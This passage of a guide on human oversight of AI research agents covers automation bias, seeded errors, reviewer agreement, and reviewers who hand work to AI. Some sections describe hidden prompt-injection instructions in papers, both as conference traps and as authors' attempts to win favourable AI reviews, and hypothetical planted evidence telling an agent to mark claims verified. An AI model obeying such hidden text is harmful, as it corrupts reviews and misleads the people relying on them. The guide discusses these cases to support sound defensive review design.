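The three groups performed almost equally when the suggestions were good. Experience mattered only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the most experienced readers got more than half the cases wrong. A team that judges its reviewers on ordinary work could therefore easily miss which ones are reliable.

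*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) supports the same conclusion for language models. It randomised 20 radiology residents to work through written cases with AI risk estimates. Residents at the more advanced of two training levels had about a tenth the odds of automation bias, though the size of that difference is very uncertain with so few people.

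Checking the AI's answer online doesn't necessarily help. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged answers from a system they knew was usually, but not always, right. After researching the questions online, they became more confident in the system's answers, even the wrong ones. A reviewer who doubts the winter range and searches the web may well find the same press release that misled the agent. In another experiment from the paper, showing people arguments for both possible answers improved their accuracy when the AI was wrong, but not overall.

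Reviewers may also accept a claim they would have marked "unable to tell" once they have read the agent's confident version. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice are less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they earn money for accuracy.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where workers earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks from their own work, and the few similar studies that did find it found much less. Reviewers who know the subject and care about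 the outcome should therefore do better than most of the published figures suggest, although they may still do badly, as the physicians in the trial did.

### How often users of AI agents say yes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before it ran most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. The same people can evidently refuse. Plans come up less often and give them something to think about, whereas permission requests arrive by the dozen and are nearly all harmless.

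The 97% alone therefore doesn't show that anyone was careless. To test for carelessness, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated check that replaces the requests. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk. Those who had clicked through 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the decline. Approving a command takes a second, while judging a claim takes minutes, so 13.6% is not an estimate of what research reviewers would catch.

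Users also found ways to avoid the requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A research team that requires a verdict on all 40 claims in every report can expect reviewers to adopt similar shortcuts, such as a button that accepts all remaining claims.

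### Countermeasures and what they cost

The best-supported measure is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* summarises experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. One of them, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), tested 199 people and found that several designs that made them think before accepting AI advice reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a manager who asks reviewers which design they prefer may end up with the least effective one.

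An evidence document makes it harder for reviewers to answer before seeing the AI's answer, because the claim is itself that answer. Software can turn the claim into a question. The reviewer sees "How much range did the buses lose in winter?" instead of "battery buses lose 30% of their range", with a link to the trial report, and enters a figure before the agent's appears. If this adds five minutes to each of the four top-tier claims in the bus report, it takes 20 minutes, as long as four of the five random checks that the two-hour budget allows. It is worth doing for the claims that determine the size of the fleet, but probably not for the others.

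*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Comparing a passage with a claim is easy, which is another reason to put the passage before the agent's argument.

Many forms require a reason for each verdict. There is less evidence for this practice, and some reason to doubt it. In 1983 Bainbridge described making operators keep a log as a classic way to hold their attention, but noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer can likewise write "source checked" without checking the source. Asking for the sentence that settles the matter, with its page number, is more demanding, because the reviewer has to open the source and software can confirm that the sentence is there.

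The form should ask for this sentence whether the reviewer accepts a claim or corrects it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If accepting a claim takes one click and correcting it takes a paragraph, tired reviewers are more likely to accept it. Finding a passage for each of the 16 claims that get a check in the bus report might take a minute, or 16 minutes in all.

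Slowing people down seems an obvious remedy, but it has done poorly against the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list what others have tried:

- A delay before people could respond failed to eliminate the effect.
- Showing people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at yet didn't make their searches more thorough.
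- Filming people improved detection overall, but rare targets remained just as much harder to find than common ones.
- Having two people search gave conflicting results.

Requiring reviewers to keep each source open for three minutes resembles the delay and will probably help as little. Mixing in extra targets that the experimenters knew about did work, and seeded errors are based on the same idea.

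Taylor and colleagues asked people which item most resembled the target instead of whether a target was present, and the effect vanished. The effect returned when a later study added a yes-or-no decision about the chosen item. This method would be useless at an airport because it would flag an item in every bag. In a research report it would take little time, because a reviewer who has to name the claim most likely to be wrong can spend ten minutes checking that one, even if it usually turns out to be fine. Nobody seems to have tested this on research reports.

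The evidence for limiting session length is indirect. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it, and Anthropic's testers got worse as their sessions went on. Neither result gives a limit for reading research, which is more varied than watching a dial. A team can find its own limit by comparing how many errors its reviewers find in the first and second hours, then weighing any drop against the time that extra breaks take.

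Rotating reviewers is more often recommended than tested. The idea is that someone who hasn't seen 40 good reports from the same agent will trust it less. But the pilot by Huang and colleagues suggests that moving reviewers between subjects wastes their expertise. It makes more sense to keep each reviewer on one subject and rotate which agents' work, or which kinds of claim, they check. This works only if the team has at least two people who know the same subject.

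Showing reviewers their own misses can work, but the form of the feedback matters. If reviewers learn the outcome of every verdict, they mostly learn that the claims were fine, and Caruso and colleagues' results suggest that this makes them demand even more evidence before objecting. A monthly summary containing only the missed errors should avoid this. The pooled data show no reliable effect from summaries after a block of images, though all of those estimates come from one publication. In a mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues cite, summaries that exaggerated people's misses made them flag too much. A manager who exaggerated colleagues' misses would lose their trust as soon as they found out, so it makes sense to report only real ones.

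### The Glasgow sequence

A procedure from the University of Glasgow combines several of these ideas in four steps: a person appraises the material, an AI appraises it independently, someone compares the two appraisals, and an adjudicator settles any differences. Here is how it could work for the bus report, using invented figures.

1. The reviewer receives the trial report, the route schedules and the question of how many routes need a midday charge, but not the agent's answer. She finds that the buses managed 168 km on days below −10 °C and 197 km over the whole winter. Twelve routes are longer than 168 km and three are longer than 197 km. She writes "three on a typical winter day, twelve on the coldest days", and the software locks her entry.
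2. An AI receives the same documents in a fresh session, without her answer or the original report. It returns "twelve".
3. A colleague puts the two answers side by side. They agree on the trial, the page and the 168 km, and disagree about which days the city should plan for.
4. An adjudicator who wrote neither answer reads pages 14 and 17 and asks the department how many days below −10 °C it has to cover. The city has about ten a year, so the report now gives both figures and explains when each applies.

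The order matters most in the first two steps. If the reviewer had seen "twelve" first, she could easily have checked that twelve routes exceed 168 km, found the arithmetic correct and accepted the answer. Locking her entry also records her independent judgment, so the team can measure automation bias directly by counting how often she later switches to the AI's answer and how often the switch was a mistake. It helps if the adjudicator doesn't know which answer came from the AI, as in Gartlehner and colleagues' comparison of data extraction.

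The procedure doesn't catch errors that the reviewer and the AI both miss, because nobody adjudicates when they agree. If the reviewer misses 30% of errors and the AI misses 20%, both miss only 6% as long as their misses are unrelated. If she also misses every error the AI misses, both miss 20%. Here neither of them asked about the electricity connection, because the question didn't mention it.

The full sequence also takes a lot of time. Suppose the reviewer needs 20 minutes, the comparison five and the adjudicator 15. The team has then spent 40 minutes on one claim, a third of the time available for the whole report. The experiments support the first step, deciding before seeing the AI's answer. The other steps are included mainly because they are a reasonable way to organise the rest of the review.

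### Warning signs in the records

An evidence document that records verdicts, reasons and times will show some patterns that could mean reviewers have stopped checking, though each pattern also has an innocent explanation.

| Pattern | Possible problem | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept nearly every claim | They accept by default | The agent is good, or machine checks have already removed the bad claims | Have a colleague recheck some accepted claims without seeing the verdicts |
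| A few seconds per claim | Nobody opened the source | The reviewer read one source and then judged ten claims that rest on it | Check whether anyone opened the source at all |
| Verdicts arrive in bursts, often before a deadline | Someone is clearing the queue | The reviewer reads on paper and enters the verdicts together | Ask for the notes, or compare the bursts with the claims' difficulty |
| "Unable to tell" never appears | Reviewers guess, or follow the agent | Each claim goes to the right specialist | Ask the reviewer to explain a few difficult verdicts |
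| The same reason in row after row | The reviewer pasted it | Many claims depend on the same passage | See whether the reason names that passage |

The approval rate is the easiest of these figures to collect but one of the hardest to interpret. If 5% of claims are wrong, a reviewer who notices every error accepts 95% of claims, and one who notices half accepts 97.5%. Over 60 claims, that is an expected three objections against one or two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A long run with no objections is more informative. With the same error rate, a perfect reviewer would accept 100 claims in a row only 0.6% of the time, and a reviewer who notices half of the errors would do so about 8% of the time. A run of several hundred acceptances therefore suggests that either the work is excellent or the reviewer is not reading it.

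These figures can help a manager decide when to talk with a reviewer, but they make bad targets. Reviewers who know that their manager tracks seconds per claim can leave the page open without reading it. If the manager rewards objections, reviewers will find something to object to even when the work is sound.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the best-known law on human oversight of AI, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Those people must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the article's term for the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

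None of this applies yet, because the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An agent that writes reports about bus fleets probably falls outside these categories, but many organisations will copy the rules anyway.

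Article 14's duty is weak where reviewers fail, because it relies on their being aware of automation bias. Instructions and training can achieve roughly that awareness, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither prevents the bias. The AI's errors lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had the training and the authority to ignore it. Article 14 also sets no minimum time per decision and no minimum detection rate for reviewers. It generally requires two people to confirm each match separately only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

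An organisation could therefore appoint a qualified reviewer, train her, give her a stop button and still hand her 60 reports a week. Her approvals would create the responsibility vacuum that Romanchuk and Bondar describe. If one of the reports led to a bad decision, she would probably get the blame. Naito cites the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the responsibility for a system's failure without having had real control over it.

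## Testing and improving what reviewers enter

A reviewer's verdict can be wrong. In a study by Huang and colleagues, specialists who checked research reports judged only about 60% of the test claims correctly. A process that treats every verdict as final will therefore let some of its reviewers' mistakes into the report.

### What a useful entry contains

Suppose the bus report puts the cost of charging equipment for the depot at €1.8 million. Here are three possible entries for that claim, with invented figures:

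| Entry | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|
| "Accept" | Marks the claim as checked. If the supplier changes its prices, nobody can tell whether the verdict still holds. |
| "Not convinced, please strengthen" | Finds two more sources that put the cost near €1.8 million and cites them. |
| "Correct. €1.8 million covers 30 chargers at €60,000 each, but page 6 of the quotation adds €0.9 million for the grid connection. I opened the quotation and redid the sum. I did not check how long the prices are valid. 85% confident." | Changes the figure to €2.7 million, reopens the total budget and lists the validity of the prices as an open question. |

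The vague comment may well be the worst of the three. The reviewer was right to have doubts, but the agent couldn't know what they were, so the wrong figure now has more citations.

The third entry gives a verdict, a reason, what the reviewer opened or reran, what the reviewer did not check, and a confidence level. The confidence level should be a number so that software can send any verdict with confidence below, say, 70% to a second reviewer. After a few months, the team can check whether verdicts given at 85% confidence are right about 85% of the time.

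An entry like this takes perhaps two minutes to write, so writing one for each of the 16 claims checked in the bus report would take about half an hour of the two hours available. It makes sense to require the full entry for top-tier claims and for every correction or rejection, and only a verdict and a passage for the rest.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) collected human judgments on how AI agents handle private information, using a form worth copying. Annotators compare two AI responses, tick whether each one leaks sensitive information or leaves out something relevant, and pick the better one on a five-point scale or choose "Unsure/Flag for Review". They then explain their choice in writing. The form shows them an AI's comparison of the two responses only after they submit all this. A language model later audits the explanations. It is instructed to check only whether each explanation cites specific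 content and argues for the side the annotator picked, not which response was better. A team could run the same audit on its evidence document to catch a reviewer who clicks "accept" and then writes a reason for rejecting.

### Seeded errors

A well-written entry can still be wrong, and ordinary work rarely shows how many errors a reviewer missed. One way to estimate this is to use seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in the material to measure how many errors reviewers find. Ecologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of a later catch has marks.

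Suppose a colleague seeds 20 errors into a month's reports, and a reviewer finds 12 of them, along with nine real ones. The reviewer's detection rate on the seeds is 12/20, or 60%. If the nine real errors are also 60% of the total, then

real errors = 9 / 0.6 = 15

and the reviewer missed six.

The estimate assumes that seeded and real errors are equally hard to find, which can easily be false. Suppose ten of the seeds were wrong numbers, of which the reviewer found nine, and the other ten were missing conditions, of which she found three. Of the nine real errors she found, three were wrong numbers and six were missing conditions. Estimating each type separately gives 3/0.9 + 6/0.3, or about 23 real errors, so she missed about 14, not six. Her overall detection rate on the seeds is the same, but the first estimate was too low because the real errors were mostly of the type she is bad at finding.

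Even if the seeded errors are perfectly realistic, 20 are too few to measure a reviewer's detection rate precisely. A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 could have a true detection rate from about 39% to 78%, which puts the number of real errors between 12 and 23. A month of seeding can distinguish a careful reviewer from one who is barely reading, but it can't rank two decent reviewers.

The easiest seeds to write are also the least realistic, such as a misplaced decimal point or a city in the wrong country. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a common way to test paid annotators, using four questions chosen because earlier annotators strongly agreed on the answers. Such questions test whether someone understands the task, but they are a poor test of how that person handles hard cases. Better seeds come from the team's own list of past corrections. For example, if a past claim lacked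 the words "on the coldest days", someone can delete a similar condition from a new claim. Even these seeds will be somewhat too easy, because the list contains only errors that somebody found. Some seeds should be omissions, such as a limitation that the agent reported and the colleague removed.

Reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, so seeding errors probably also makes them more alert. This helps the reports, but the measured detection rate will then be higher than the true rate in months without seeds.

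Reviewers may resent the tests. In 2026 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tried to catch banned AI use by hiding instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, directing any AI model to use telltale phrases. This raises the same issue of trust. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who said that a trap presuming bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Nihar Shah, who ran a similar test at the ICML conference, reported overwhelming support from researchers tired of careless AI-written reviews. A team can avoid much of this resentment by telling reviewers in advance that some reports will contain seeds, and by using the results to adjust workloads before using them to judge anyone.

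Auer's experience also shows what can go wrong when test material isn't clearly separated from real material. When he converted a paper into a Word document, hidden instructions became visible, and he at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted them. He changed his mind only after finding hidden text in a second paper. A reviewer could similarly blame the agent for a seeded error, change other claims to match it, or miss it and send it to the transport department.

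To prevent this, software should insert the seeds only into the reviewer's copy and keep the original untouched. It should reveal them as soon as the reviewer submits the report, before the agent sees any corrections, and undo whatever the reviewer changed because of them. Somebody must check the original versions of the seeded claims, since a verdict on an altered claim doesn't apply to the original. Twenty seeds add two and a half hours a month at 7.5 minutes a claim, the team's average for its main reports.

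### Agreement between reviewers

A second reviewer gives another view of quality without planting anything. Suppose two reviewers independently judge the same 100 claims:

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 85 | 5 |
| First reviewer rejects | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 claims, which sounds excellent. But each accepts 90% of claims, so they would agree often even if they had never read a word. Two people who accept 90% at random both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, for an expected agreement of 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

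κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

= (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These two reviewers achieved less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. With only 100 claims, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If the reviewers had both accepted 45 claims, both rejected 45 and split on the same ten, agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.8. A team therefore shouldn't compare kappa for sourced facts, which are mostly right, with kappa for conclusions, which are often wrong. If both reviewers accept everything, kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

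The table can also be used to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed, which is more useful than kappa. Suppose all 15 rejected claims were wrong. The second reviewer's ten rejections can then serve as seeds for the first reviewer, who found five of them, a detection rate of 50%. The first reviewer's ten rejections are therefore about half of all the errors, so there are about 20 in total and the two reviewers missed about five. This works only if they judge independently and the errors are about equally hard to find. If both reviewers overlook the same difficult errors, the estimate is too low.

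### How far paid experts differ

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science and publishes their evaluations. Most papers get two evaluators, who write a critique and rate the paper from 0 to 100 on seven criteria, relative to serious recent work in the same area. For each rating they also give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right value.

*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared these ratings. Across 37 papers, the rank correlation between two evaluators' ratings of overall quality was 0.43, where 1 means both put the papers in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. With so few papers, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.66. Two evaluators of the same paper differed by 11 points on average, and some pairs differed by 30 to 40. The evaluators seem to know how uncertain they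 are, since their own 90% ranges often spanned 20 to 40 points.

Agreement between evaluators varied a lot by criterion. The correlation was 0.40 for claims and evidence and 0.36 for methods, but only 0.18 for how much a paper advances knowledge and −0.03 for open science. The lack of agreement on open science probably means evaluators read the criterion in different ways, so a clearer definition would likely help more than better evaluators.

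Peer review for conferences is no more consistent. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) found a correlation of 0.31 between human reviewers' overall scores on 984 language-technology papers. Reviewers agreed more about rejected papers (0.41, based on only 26 papers) than accepted ones (0.21). Hatzel and colleagues also describe an experiment in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

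Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of papers. The Unjournal picks work it expects to matter, and it's hard to rank papers that are all fairly good. Reviewers should also find it easier to agree on a verdict about one claim than on a score for a whole paper. Still, a team that asks reviewers to rate each report from 0 to 100 shouldn't read much into a five-point difference between two agents' scores.

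Disagreement is informative when reviewers have looked at different things. One reviewer accepts €1.8 million because it matches the quotation, and another corrects it to €2.7 million because the grid connection is missing. Averaging their answers would give €2.25 million, which is wrong either way. The team can find the right figure only by comparing the reviewers' reasons, so the form should collect reasons before anyone counts the answers. Reviewers may also disagree because the question has two reasonable readings or because the evidence is thin, and the team should then tell the department so in the report.

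Disagreement between two reviewers is noise when nothing about the claim explains it. The simplest test is to give one reviewer some old claims again after a few months, without showing her the earlier verdicts. If she contradicts herself as often as she contradicts her colleague, the two probably don't hold different views, and the task needs more time or clearer instructions.

### Reviewers who hand the task to AI

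All these measures assume that the reviewer wrote the entry, but increasingly an AI did. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers and reported in *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) that 53% of reviewers use AI tools. Use ranged from 31% in North America to 77% in China, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026). Of those who use AI, 59% have it help write the review, according to the Italian site TecnoAndroid. In a separate 2025 survey by IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, 32% of respondents had used generative AI when reviewing. These figures don't show how many reviewers let an AI judge the work.

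Conferences have tried to count AI-generated reviews. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, used labels from a commercial detector, which classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. But detectors disagree widely. *Sem-Detect* (2026) ran that detector and its own on reviews of about 600 ICLR papers. The commercial detector labelled 24% as AI-generated and Sem-Detect's labelled 5%, mostly because Sem-Detect's put doubtful cases in a category for human reviews polished by AI. ICLR uses detectors only to decide which reviews to look at, and requires concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references, before it punishes anyone.

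The firmest evidence comes from ICML 2026, which had two rules for reviewers, one banning AI and one allowing it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either rule was fine. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers tested compliance. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file telling any AI to include both in its review. The chance of drawing a given pair is below one in ten billion, so an AI almost certainly wrote any review containing both.

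The organisers checked every match by hand and found 795 reviews, by 506 people, that broke the ban. They rejected 497 papers submitted by the reviewers involved. The 795 were about 1% of all reviews, but many reviewers weren't under the ban, so the share among those who had promised not to use AI must be higher. The trap also catches only careless people, because a reviewer can escape it by rewriting the AI's text or typing in the paper's main points.

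The problem can be much worse among paid annotators. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 people to answer a survey about drones and recorded what they copied and pasted. In the basic version of the survey, 8% of participants on the platform Prolific showed signs of AI use, compared with 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Nobody on Prolific admitted using AI. When they asked another Prolific group not to use it, the share fell to zero, but with 50 people in each group this could be chance. When they blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the answers were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

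Better-paid workers also use AI to do their work. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors who rate answers to help improve OpenAI's models have been fired for it. Some of these projects involve more than 10,000 people, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. The guidelines forbid auditors to use AI detectors and tell them to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. Another contractor, who had worked for several companies, admitted to sometimes choosing answers at random or picking the worst one on purpose. Seeded errors would catch this behavior, which a search for AI-written text would miss.

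People who run such studies often don't know what to look for. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, nine of whom said they used AI to fill in the survey. Of the 155, 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 of those had noticed AI-written answers. Their most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion, each named by 64%. Speed may be a poor clue. In Xu and Malkin's data, the suspected AI users took longer than everyone else, with a median of ten minutes compared with about six, although that difference could be chance.

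### What undisclosed AI use costs

An organisation pays a reviewer for an opinion based on knowledge or reading that the agent didn't have. If the reviewer pastes the claim into a chatbot and copies the answer, the organisation has paid a person's rate for an AI opinion it could have got itself within minutes, and that opinion appears under the reviewer's name.

The copied entry also makes the team's statistics overstate how well the review is working. Suppose the two reviewers who each found ten of 20 errors, with five in common, had both used the same model. They might have flagged the same ten, so the second reviewer would have added nothing. Yet agreement would be perfect, with a kappa of 1. Using one reviewer's rejections as seeds for the other would give an estimate of ten errors in total and none missed, when ten remained.

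Baumann and colleagues had AI models review 60 ICLR papers and found that the models' reviews of a paper were more alike than the human ones. Among the reviews actually submitted to ICLR, human scores predicted the final decision better than scores from AI-generated reviews. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time, compared with 71% for scores from AI-generated reviews. This comparison is slightly unfair to the AI reviews, because the committees that made the decisions could read the reviews and may have ignored those that looked machine-written.

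A manager who reads entries one at a time may prefer the ones copied from an AI. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI answers to one open question were longer (a median of 31 words against 12) and covered four themes instead of one. The suspected AI answers also gave a distorted picture of what people wanted. About 30% of the other participants asked for their data to be deleted, but only 11% of the suspected AI users did. Copied entries look alike only when they are read side by side. TecnoAndroid reports that two Italian researchers, Tripepi and Fusaro, noticed the problem only because a journal sent them two identical reviews of the same paper. The editor discarded both and looked for new reviewers.

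Reviewers may still have good uses for AI. At ICLR 2025, an AI read more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and privately suggested improvements, for instance where a comment was vague. Baumann and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions updated their reviews. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* (2025) reports that authors' replies were 48 words longer on average when the reviewer had been selected for feedback, and that those reviewers also wrote longer responses. Length is a weak measure of quality, but the study was randomised, so the feedback did cause people to engage more. In 2026, NeurIPS set up a more direct test that randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with an AI they can use freely, or with an AI and structured guidance.

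The ICLR reviewers wrote their reviews before the AI commented on them. That order preserves the reviewers' independent judgment and still lets the AI catch a careless sentence. It also needs some protection, because limited use of AI can grow. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays New Scientist interviews with people paid to train AI models. One of them began by using a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines, and later found it easier to run everything through the chatbot.

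Reviewers should be allowed to use AI after they have locked their own verdict, and should be asked to record what they used it for. They shouldn't be penalized for honest answers, or they will always enter "none". The form should also state plainly when an answer must be a person's own judgment, because some AI agents respect such a request. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked AI agents that operate a web browser to fill in a survey that requested human answers. Claude and Gemini refused every time, and Perplexity completed the survey in seven of 30 attempts.

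### Choosing, paying and informing reviewers

Reviewers are more likely to judge for themselves if they know the subject. The depot manager can tell at a glance whether 30 chargers fit in the yard, while a generalist would have to look it up and may well ask a chatbot. A team can match claims to reviewers by type as well as by topic, sending calculations to whoever has found the most seeded calculation errors. If a reviewer answers "unable to tell", the claim should go to someone else, and the answer should not count against the reviewer.

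Paying reviewers per verdict rewards speed. A reviewer who gets €5 a claim earns €20 an hour by spending 15 minutes on each claim and €100 an hour by spending three. Paying by the hour, with an expected number of claims, removes most of the incentive to rush. One worker in the New Scientist interviews argued that companies wanting quality data should offer quality contracts instead of starvation wages on projects that end without warning. Higher pay alone probably won't solve the problem, though. International Business Times reports rates above $50 an hour for some of OpenAI's rating work.

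Conferences can't pay thousands of reviewers, so some rely on punishment. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* lets the organisers reject all the papers of a reviewer who submits low-quality reviews. This may deter the worst behaviour, but it also gives reviewers a reason to submit reviews that look thorough, and AI is very good at writing those.

Reviewers also need to see that their entries matter. Klotzbücher and colleagues followed 57 Unjournal evaluations and found that 16 received a formal written response from the authors and at least five led to clear, substantial revisions. An in-house team can do better with almost no extra work, because its evidence document already records the action taken on each claim. A short weekly list could show each reviewer which corrections changed a report and which were overruled, and why.

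Whether to put reviewers' names on entries depends on who reads them. The Unjournal publishes its evaluations, which Klotzbücher and colleagues think may make evaluators try harder. ICLR also publishes its reviews, and says this lets outsiders find problems that appear only across thousands of reviews. But a named junior reviewer may hesitate to reject a claim that the department head likes. A reasonable compromise is to store the name with every entry, show it to whoever audits the process, and hide it from the department and any second reviewer. The auditor needs the name to calculate detection rates, and the second reviewer should judge the claim without knowing who judged it first.

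### Evidence that reviewers contribute

When a reviewer adds a source, the agent may use it throughout the report and in later reports, so a bad source can do more damage than a bad verdict. New evidence should therefore be marked as unverified, and no claim should rely on it until someone other than the contributor has checked it.

Some contributed evidence is false, though wholly invented references are still rare in print. TecnoAndroid describes a study led by Columbia University that examined 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers and found 1,135 that couldn't be traced, spread over 619 papers. Software can catch invented references by looking them up. When the document is real, the checker has to read the cited passage, just as for the agent's own sources. It also helps to ask how the contributor came across the document. A trial report from a bus manufacturer's sales office may be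 accurate but may have been chosen because it favours the manufacturer.

Duplicate sources make weak evidence look strong, as when several documents describe the same 20 buses. One person can also appear as several contributors. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of Xu and Malkin's participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that a few people filled in many surveys. If anyone outside the organisation can contribute, ten matching submissions may come from one person. The team should count independent datasets and identified contributors rather than submissions.

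Planted evidence could contain hidden instructions for the agent to ignore contrary trials or mark a claim as verified. According to TecnoAndroid, *Nature* confirmed in 2025 that 18 research papers contained hidden instructions, some in white text on a white background. Authors had added them to win favourable reviews from AI models. Auer found hidden text just by converting a file, and software can check every contribution for it by extracting all the text and comparing it with what a person sees on the page. Because this won't catch everything, the agent that reads contributed files shouldn't be able to change verdicts or send anything outside the organisation.

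If a source turns out to be bad, the team has to find every claim that used it. That is easy if each contribution has its own number and nearly impossible if the agent has blended the contributions into the text.

### A one-month audit

The following procedure tests all of this for the team with three reviewers. It takes about 25 of the 28 hours that their schedule leaves free in four weeks, so a busy month is a bad time to start.

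1. Before the month begins, tell the reviewers what will happen and write down what counts as an error. Decide which results would lead to a change, so that nobody can explain away a bad figure afterwards.
2. In the first week, read 50 recent entries. Count how many give a reason that an agent could act on, and how many name something the reviewer opened. Put the entries side by side and look for repeated wording.
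3. Each week, seed five errors among the claims that reviewers are due to check, including at least one omission. Reveal them when the reviewer submits the report, and check the original claims.
4. In the second and third weeks, have a second reviewer judge 100 claims without seeing the first verdicts. Calculate kappa, then have a third person settle every disagreement and record whether it came from a mistake, a different reading of the question or thin evidence.
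5. In the third week, trace 20 sources that people contributed. Check that each one exists, supports the claim and isn't a copy of another, and search the files for hidden text.
6. In the last week, ask each reviewer privately how they use AI and what they tend to skip. Promise beforehand that the answers won't count against them.
7. Estimate the number of missed errors, by type where there are enough seeds. If reviewers found fewer than half of the seeds, give them fewer claims and more time for each. If they found most of the wrong numbers but few of the omissions, change the form or the instructions first. Make one change at a time and repeat the seeding the following month, because with 20 seeds a rise from 12 found to 14 could easily be luck.

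## Using AI systems as reviewers

If human reviewers miss too many errors or can't keep up, an organisation can give some of the reviewing to an AI. An AI reviewer is a language model, often with tools for searching and running code, that reads a report and lists its faults or gives a verdict. It finishes in minutes and reads the last page as closely as the first. How much it helps depends on how many errors it finds and whether people would have missed them.

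### Three ways to divide the work

An AI can screen research before a person sees it, give a second opinion after a person has judged it, or decide by itself while people audit some of its decisions.

| Arrangement | Human workload | Independence of the human verdict | Who can catch an error the AI misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI screens first | Falls, if people skip what the AI clears | Weak, if the reviewer sees the AI's findings | Nobody, apart from random checks |
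| AI gives a second opinion | Rises slightly, because someone has to compare the two | Strong, if the reviewer locks in a verdict first | The reviewer |
| AI decides, people audit | As large as the team makes the audit | Strong, if auditors don't see the AI's verdict, but most claims get no human verdict | The auditors, for the claims they sample |

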